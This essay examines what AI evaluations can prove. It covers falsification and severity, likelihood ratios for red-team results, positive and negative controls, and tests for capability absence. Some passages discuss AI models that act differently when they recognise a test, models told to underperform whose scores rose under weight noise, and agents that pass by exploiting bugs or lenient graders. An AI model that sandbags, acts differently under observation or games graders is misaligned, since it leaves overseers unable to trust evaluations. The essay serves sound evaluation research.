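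An agent that can't tell a test from real use must behave the same way in both, however clever or dishonest it is. This is the argument for making tests for covert action realistic. But the test has to seem realistic to the agent, and one that convinces the evaluator may not convince a more perceptive agent.

Mahran illustrates his main results with a judge who grades worked solutions by looking only at the final digit. One agent reads an 8 as a 3, so it has to give the same reply to both and must fail at least one if the judge tries both. In general, an agent that can't distinguish two inputs will fail a test that includes both, if no single reply is acceptable for both. A second agent reads the digits correctly and also notices whether the reasoning is valid, while a third notices only the digits. These two can give the judge the same answers, so she can't tell that the second notices more.

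If the evaluator tries every case, a pass on a suitable test shows that the agent draws every distinction the evaluator draws, but not how many more it draws. A failure shows that the agent misses a distinction only if the agent is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it can. An uncooperative agent may have chosen to fail. Mahran concludes that a developer has to assume an AI model is cooperative to argue from behaviour alone that it lacks an ability.

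The evaluator needs to see more of what the agent produces, because harder questions alone are not enough to learn more. In the example, adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning would let the two judges together establish that a cooperative agent notices invalid arguments. Another judge who looks only at the final digit would add nothing.

The theorems have less force for real AI models than they may seem to. An AI model that can repeat its prompt word for word draws every possible distinction in Mahran's sense, even if it understands none of them. The result about unavoidable failures therefore hardly applies to it, and its wrong answers show a lack of competence rather than of perception. The results about passing show what an agent *could* do, not what it is likely to do or able to work out, so they don't imply that o3's good behaviour in tests is a pretence.

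Trying every case is also impossible in practice, and randomness weakens the guarantee of detection. An agent that can't tell two inputs apart but answers at random has up to a one-in-four chance of passing both. With five independent attempts at each input, its chance of passing them all is less than one in a thousand. The theory doesn't cover agents that remember earlier trials.

Mahran cites an experiment that altered the network itself. Researchers told AI models to underperform and then added random noise to their internal weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of AI model and benchmark, although noise normally makes an AI model worse. This result is consistent with the theory's limits on behavioural tests, because the noise turns the AI model into a different agent, which may no longer act on the instruction.

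## Can trials refute competence, and can they confirm it?

Most claims about agents concern whether, or how often, the agent succeeds. There are three kinds, which are easy to confuse, and a single trial affects each differently:

| Claim | After one valid failure | After one valid success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always succeeds | False | Still open |
| The agent succeeds at least 90% of the time | Less credible | More credible |
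| The agent can succeed under some conditions | Still open | True |

A trial is valid if it met the stated conditions and the grader recorded the outcome correctly. One set of trials can provide evidence about all three claims. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's first ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack prove that it can succeed and that it doesn't always succeed, but they leave its success rate very uncertain.

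### Swans and unicorns

Karl Popper argued in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that observations can disprove a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, no matter how many white swans have been seen. Scientists test a theory by deriving a prediction from it and checking whether the prediction is true. A false prediction refutes the theory, but a theory that passes may still fail a later test. Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", and denied that surviving them shows that it is true or even probable. In his view, an evaluator could disprove the claim that an agent always succeeds but could never prove it.

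By contrast, a single success can confirm a capability claim, but failures can't refute it. Popper made the same point about "unicorns exist", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Nobody can show that claim to be false, because someone who finds no unicorn in one place might still find one elsewhere. Similarly, "this agent can break into a bank's network" means that some combination of prompt, tools and effort would lead the agent to succeed, and an evaluator can't try every combination. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what an AI system can do, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models dangerous-capability testing as a way to estimate a lower bound.

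The lower bound can be far below what the model can do. For example, many of Claude Opus 4.5's early failures on CORE-Bench disappeared once Anthropic fixed the tests and changed the harness.

### How much one trial counts

An agent with a 90% success rate can produce any mixture of successes and failures, so trials can make a claim about its rate more or less credible but can't prove or refute it. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly each trial favors one success rate over another. The table compares pairs of success rates.

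| Rates compared | One success | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 90% | Favours 100% by 1.11 to 1 | Rules out 100% |
| 99% and 90% | Favours 99% by 1.1 to 1 | Favours 90% by 10 to 1 |
| 60% and 40% | Favours 60% by 1.5 to 1 | Favours 40% by 1.5 to 1 |
| 10% and 1% | Favours 10% by 10 to 1 | Favours 1% by 1.1 to 1 |
| 10% and 0% | Rules out 0% | Favours 0% by 1.11 to 1 |

The top row corresponds to Popper's swans, where one counterexample refutes a universal claim, and the bottom row to his unicorns, where one instance confirms that something exists. In the rows between, the asymmetry shrinks, disappears and then reverses. When the success rate is high under both hypotheses, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because failures are rare and their frequency differs by a large factor between the hypotheses. When the success rate is low under both, a success is stronger evidence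 for the same reason. So a trial can count more heavily against a claim of high reliability than for it.

Trials can also support a claim of competence, though more slowly than they can refute it. Suppose the claim is that an agent succeeds 99% of the time, and the alternative is 90%. It takes about 24 successes to offset one failure, but an agent with a 99% success rate fails on average only once in a hundred trials. Each trial of that agent gives an average of 0.10 bits of evidence for the claim, while each trial of a 90% agent gives an average of 0.21 bits against it. Over a long series, refuting the claim is therefore only about twice as fast as supporting it.

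### Did the agent fail, or did the test?

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels slower in water. Some physicists concluded that light could not consist of projectiles. But the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, and Duhem thought that physicists could have kept the projectile hypothesis by changing those assumptions.

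When a coding agent fails a task, the evaluator faces the same problem. She has assumed that the task is solvable, that the grader accepts every correct solution and that the server stayed up. Such assumptions can fail in practice. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in at least 82 of them.

Popper accepted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", since someone can always blame the experiment. He answered with rules of method instead of logic. One rule is to accept an extra assumption that rescues a theory only if it makes the theory easier to test. For example, a developer who blames the grader for an agent's failure should expect a human's correct solution to fail too, and the evaluator can check this. If the human's solution passes, the developer can no longer blame the grader. Calling the failure a fluke predicts nothing, so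 it gives no reason to dismiss the failure.

Popper also counted a theory as refuted only if the effect that contradicts it is reproducible. This rule needs adapting for agents, because an agent that fails once in 50 trials probably won't fail the next time, even though its failure was real. The evaluator should expect to reproduce the failure rate, not the individual failure. She can check whether a single failure was valid by reading the record of the run.

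Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. An evaluator can work like the watchmaker on the grader and the task files, which she can test without the agent, but she has to work like the doctor on the AI model, because she can't take it apart and check its skills one by one.

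Inferring competence from success also requires assumptions, because the agent may have remembered the answer, exploited a bug or got past a lenient grader. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that completing a task "conclusively establishes" a capability. An evaluator can look for these problems with a negative control, a case in which the effect should not appear. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) gives the example of researchers who look for the effects of a law in data from before it took effect. If they find any, something other than the law must be responsible. The equivalent for an agent is a task with no legitimate solution. If the agent passes it, the evaluator shouldn't trust its other successes until she knows how it passed.

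### When does passing a test support a claim?

Popper never worked out how to measure the severity of a statistical test. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) defines the severity with which a claim passes a test as the probability that the test would have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. On her account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and this probability is very high.

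Suppose an agent succeeds k times in a series of trials, and the claim is that its success rate ρ is above some value p. The severity is

$$\text{SEV}(\rho > p) = P(\text{fewer than } k \text{ successes};\ \rho = p)$$

The calculation uses the boundary value p because, of all the rates that would make the claim false, this one is the most likely to produce a good result. (*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* writes the formula with "at most" in place of "fewer than", which makes no difference for continuous measurements. For counts it matters a great deal. With "at most", a perfect record would support every claim with a severity of 1.)

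For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula reduces to 1 − p<sup>20</sup>. The table also includes the agent that succeeded 17 times.

| Claim about the success rate | Severity after 20 out of 20 | Severity after 17 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Above 80% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Above 86% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Above 90% | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Above 95% | 0.64 | 0.02 |

An agent with a success rate of 86% would fail at least once in 95% of batches of 20 trials, so 20 successes in 20 trials are good evidence that the rate is above 86%. An agent with a rate of 95% would succeed in all 20 trials 36% of the time, so the same result is weak evidence that the rate is above 95%. Mayo recommends that researchers always report at least one claim that their data do not support, and "above 95%" would be a good choice here.

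The same calculation measures how well the data support a refutation. After 14 successes in 20 trials, the claim that the success rate is below 90% passes with a severity of 0.99, and the claim that it is above 50% passes with a severity of 0.94. The same batch of trials can therefore refute one claim of competence and support a more modest one.

Severity differs from the probability that a claim is true, although the numbers can be similar. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after 20 successes in 20 trials, Bayes' rule gives a 96% probability that the rate is above 86% and a 66% probability that it is above 95%.

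Mayo's account differs more from its rivals when someone selects the results. Suppose a developer runs ten batches of 20 trials and reports only the best one, in which every trial succeeded. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 73% chance of at least one perfect batch among the ten, so the severity of the claim that the agent's success rate is above 90% falls from 0.88 to 0.27. Mayo objects that such selection doesn't change Bayes factors, because they depend only on how probable the data are under the competing hypotheses. This objection is weaker if the developer reveals all ten batches, because a Bayesian would then count all of them. If the developer hides the other nine, nobody can calculate the severity either.

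A second objection is that a Bayes factor can favour a claim just because its rival fits the data badly. In an example Mayo discusses, observing one white swan rules out "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite factor, though it hardly tests the 90% figure. Severity avoids this by testing each claim against its negation, such as "above 90%" against "90% or below".

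### A clean sheet against one failure

Safety tests often look for something an AI model should never do, so developers hope to see no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Bandana Kaur, July 2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The company may benefit from the paper's conclusion that skilled attacks are worth more than fixed lists of prompts, but anyone can check the calculations.

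Kaur's main example is a set of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a popular benchmark called AdvBench. One hypothesis is that the AI model gives a harmful answer to 1% of such prompts, and the other is that it does so half as often. A clean sheet has a likelihood ratio of

$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^{520} = 0.073$$

If none of the model's answers is harmful, the record is about 14 times as probable at a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate. A harmful answer is twice as probable at the higher rate, so replacing one harmless answer with a harmful one roughly doubles the ratio of the record's probability at 1% to its probability at 0.5%, bringing it to 0.146. This still favours the lower rate, by 2.8 bits, because the model should give about five harmful answers at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, and one is closer to the second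 number.

For rarer harms, the results are quite different. The row for 0.2% is an additional calculation by the same method.

| Harm rates compared | Clean sheet | One observed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.75 bits for the lower rate | 0.25 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
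| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

When harm is very rare, a record with no harm is almost certain under both hypotheses, so it hardly favours either. Observing one harm provides at most one bit of evidence for the higher rate, because a harm is at most twice as probable under that hypothesis.

The clean sheet and the single harm carry equal weight at a crossing point. If n is the number of prompts and the hypotheses differ by a factor of two, it lies where the higher rate is approximately

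$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n}$$

This is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000, so a larger benchmark extends the range of rates at which a result with no failures is stronger evidence.

Kaur writes that above the crossing point, a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single harm and outweighs it. This is easy to misread, because above about twice the crossing rate a single harm is also evidence of safety, as Kaur acknowledges, so there is nothing to outweigh. With 520 prompts, a clean sheet outweighs a harm that points the other way only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

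Mayo's objection about terrible rivals also applies. The probability that all 520 answers are harmless is only 0.5% if the harm rate is 1%, and 7% if it is 0.5%, so the true rate is probably lower than both. Severity is a more useful summary. The claim that the rate is below 1% passes with a severity of 0.995, "below 0.5%" with 0.93, and "below 0.1%" with only 0.41.

The same harm gives a different answer to the question of whether the model can produce the harmful output *at all*. If the chance of a false finding is 1%, a harm that the evaluators confirm is 100 times as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one, which is 6.6 bits of evidence. Kaur rightly says it is invalid to call this about 18 times as strong as the 0.38 bits from harm-free trials at the 0.1% rate, because the 6.6 bits concern a capability and the 0.38 bits concern a rate.

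How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. To justify release, a run of trials with no harm must then favour the lower harm rate by 100 to 1. This takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, but 92,097 at 0.01% and 921,028 at 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 as the most trials a developer could feasibly run, so claims about the rarest harms would need support from other evidence.

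All these figures assume independent trials, and benchmark prompts often come from a few templates. If each template produces m prompts and the correlation between their results is c, the number of prompts is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth 153, and the 3.8 bits shrink to about 1.1. Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean sheet more likely and therefore less informative. An expert who adapts each attack to the previous answer has run one trial, even if the attack takes a hundred messages.

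Developers don't always report enough to make this correction. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic states that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were that harmful, so the rate per response, which is what matters to users, is unknown.

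### Would the test have found it?

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. (Competence in this sense is closer to a capability than to a success rate.) Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with babies, who drop their favourite toys, seemingly unaware of gravity. They might know about gravity but lack the motor control to hold on. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no motor control. They showed babies a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

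The distinction can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, and his vocabulary was far smaller than that of children with similar experience. Firestone concludes that we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

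Nim's failure is informative because the researchers had ruled out the most obvious other explanation, and because children do learn to sign when people teach them. The children serve as a positive control, a case in which the effect should appear. For an AI model, the equivalent is a second model known to have the capability. If the evaluator's prompts and tools bring out the capability in the second model but not in the first, that is evidence that the first model lacks it. If they fail with both, the prompts and tools may be at fault, so the result isn't evidence that the first model lacks the capability.

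Kaur shows how to put a number on this. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a procedure draws out the harm if the model is dangerous, and q<sub>0</sub> the probability if its risk is acceptable. Each independent application that finds nothing then provides

$$\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits}$$

If an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.9 bits. A red team's usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, can't distinguish these cases.

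The positive control provides an estimate of q<sub>1</sub>. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The values used here are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain, especially for q<sub>0</sub>. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the tested model detects the test and underperforms, the true q<sub>1</sub> might be 30% instead of 90%. A failed campaign would then provide 0.36 bits of evidence instead of 3.2.

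### Concluding that a capability is absent

Even with a good control, an evaluator can't show that a success rate is exactly zero. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) therefore tests whether the rate is below a threshold that policymakers care about. The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the rate is at or above the threshold, and may declare the capability absent only if the results reject it, so too few trials lead to no verdict instead of a reassuring one. Coston's test for algorithms also starts from the assumption that the flaw is present, and the result is inconclusive if the data don't reject this.

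To show at the 5% significance level that an agent's success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row. If the true rate is 0.1%, the agent will still succeed at least once in 26% of such tests, and the evaluator won't be able to conclude that the rate is below 1%. With 473 trials, the evaluator could allow one success at the same significance level, and would reach the right conclusion 92% of the time instead of 74%.

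Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Wald's sequential test, and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Even then, the test can't stop before the floor of 299 trials, because an agent with a 1% success rate has a slightly more than 5% chance of failing 298 times in a row. The reported saving must therefore be relative to larger fixed tests, such as those that allow some successes.

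Testing several capabilities at once can require a correction. If an evaluator tests ten and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring *any* of them absent, the Bonferroni correction tests each at 0.5%, which takes 528 failures in a row for each capability. She needs this correction if she publishes ten separate verdicts. If she approves the agent only when all ten capabilities appear absent, 299 failures in a row for each are enough, because a dangerous capability that is present has at most a 5% chance of appearing absent in its own test.

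Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. More trials could correct this, but they would still measure the success rate under only one elicitation procedure. An agent that fails 299 times with a poor prompt might succeed half the time with a better one, so the statistical test doesn't replace the positive control.

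### Is behaviour enough?

An evaluator can support some claims with a sample of behaviour alone. One example is the claim that an agent scores above 86% on tasks from a fixed collection, with a particular harness. If she draws tasks at random from that collection, the agent's results predict how it will do on the rest, regardless of how the agent works internally. Such a claim may be enough for a company that wants to sort its own invoices with an agent.

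Behaviour can also be good evidence that a dangerous capability is absent if the agent falls far short of it. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. UK AISI likewise considers capability tests a good argument that weak enough systems are safe, and holds that confidence in that argument should fall as results approach a dangerous threshold.

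The argument works because weak systems fail tasks that are much easier than the dangerous one. Nobody can test directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using proxy tasks instead, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. If the model needs that knowledge to help and fails the questions despite good elicitation, it is probably not dangerous in this way. If it passes, it may still be unable to help in a laboratory. A failure on an easy prerequisite is therefore stronger evidence than a success, even though the claim is about a capability. Developers also leave a safety buffer, so that the tests give warning before the model reaches the real threshold.

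This margin shrinks as AI models improve. *Safety Cases* rates arguments from inability as weak for advanced systems, because a system that can automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. It also warns that people may give a model new tools after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability.

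There is also a more general argument that behaviour never suffices alone, because any test record fits agents that would behave differently elsewhere, as Zhang and Li proved for data analysis. Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests: a clean sheet on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another unless something links the two. On one measure of similarity, prompts from two safety benchmarks scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with real users' messages. (The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, which Kaur had no data to check.)

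The general argument is correct, but it applies equally to bridges and medicines. Every inference from a sample assumes that later cases will resemble it, and engineers and doctors accept that assumption unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. There is little reason to doubt it for an agent that sorts the same kind of invoice every day, but there are several reasons to doubt it for a frontier AI model, because attackers will search for prompts that the evaluators never tried and the model may recognise a test. The developer of such a model needs evidence from outside the test results that the assumption holds.
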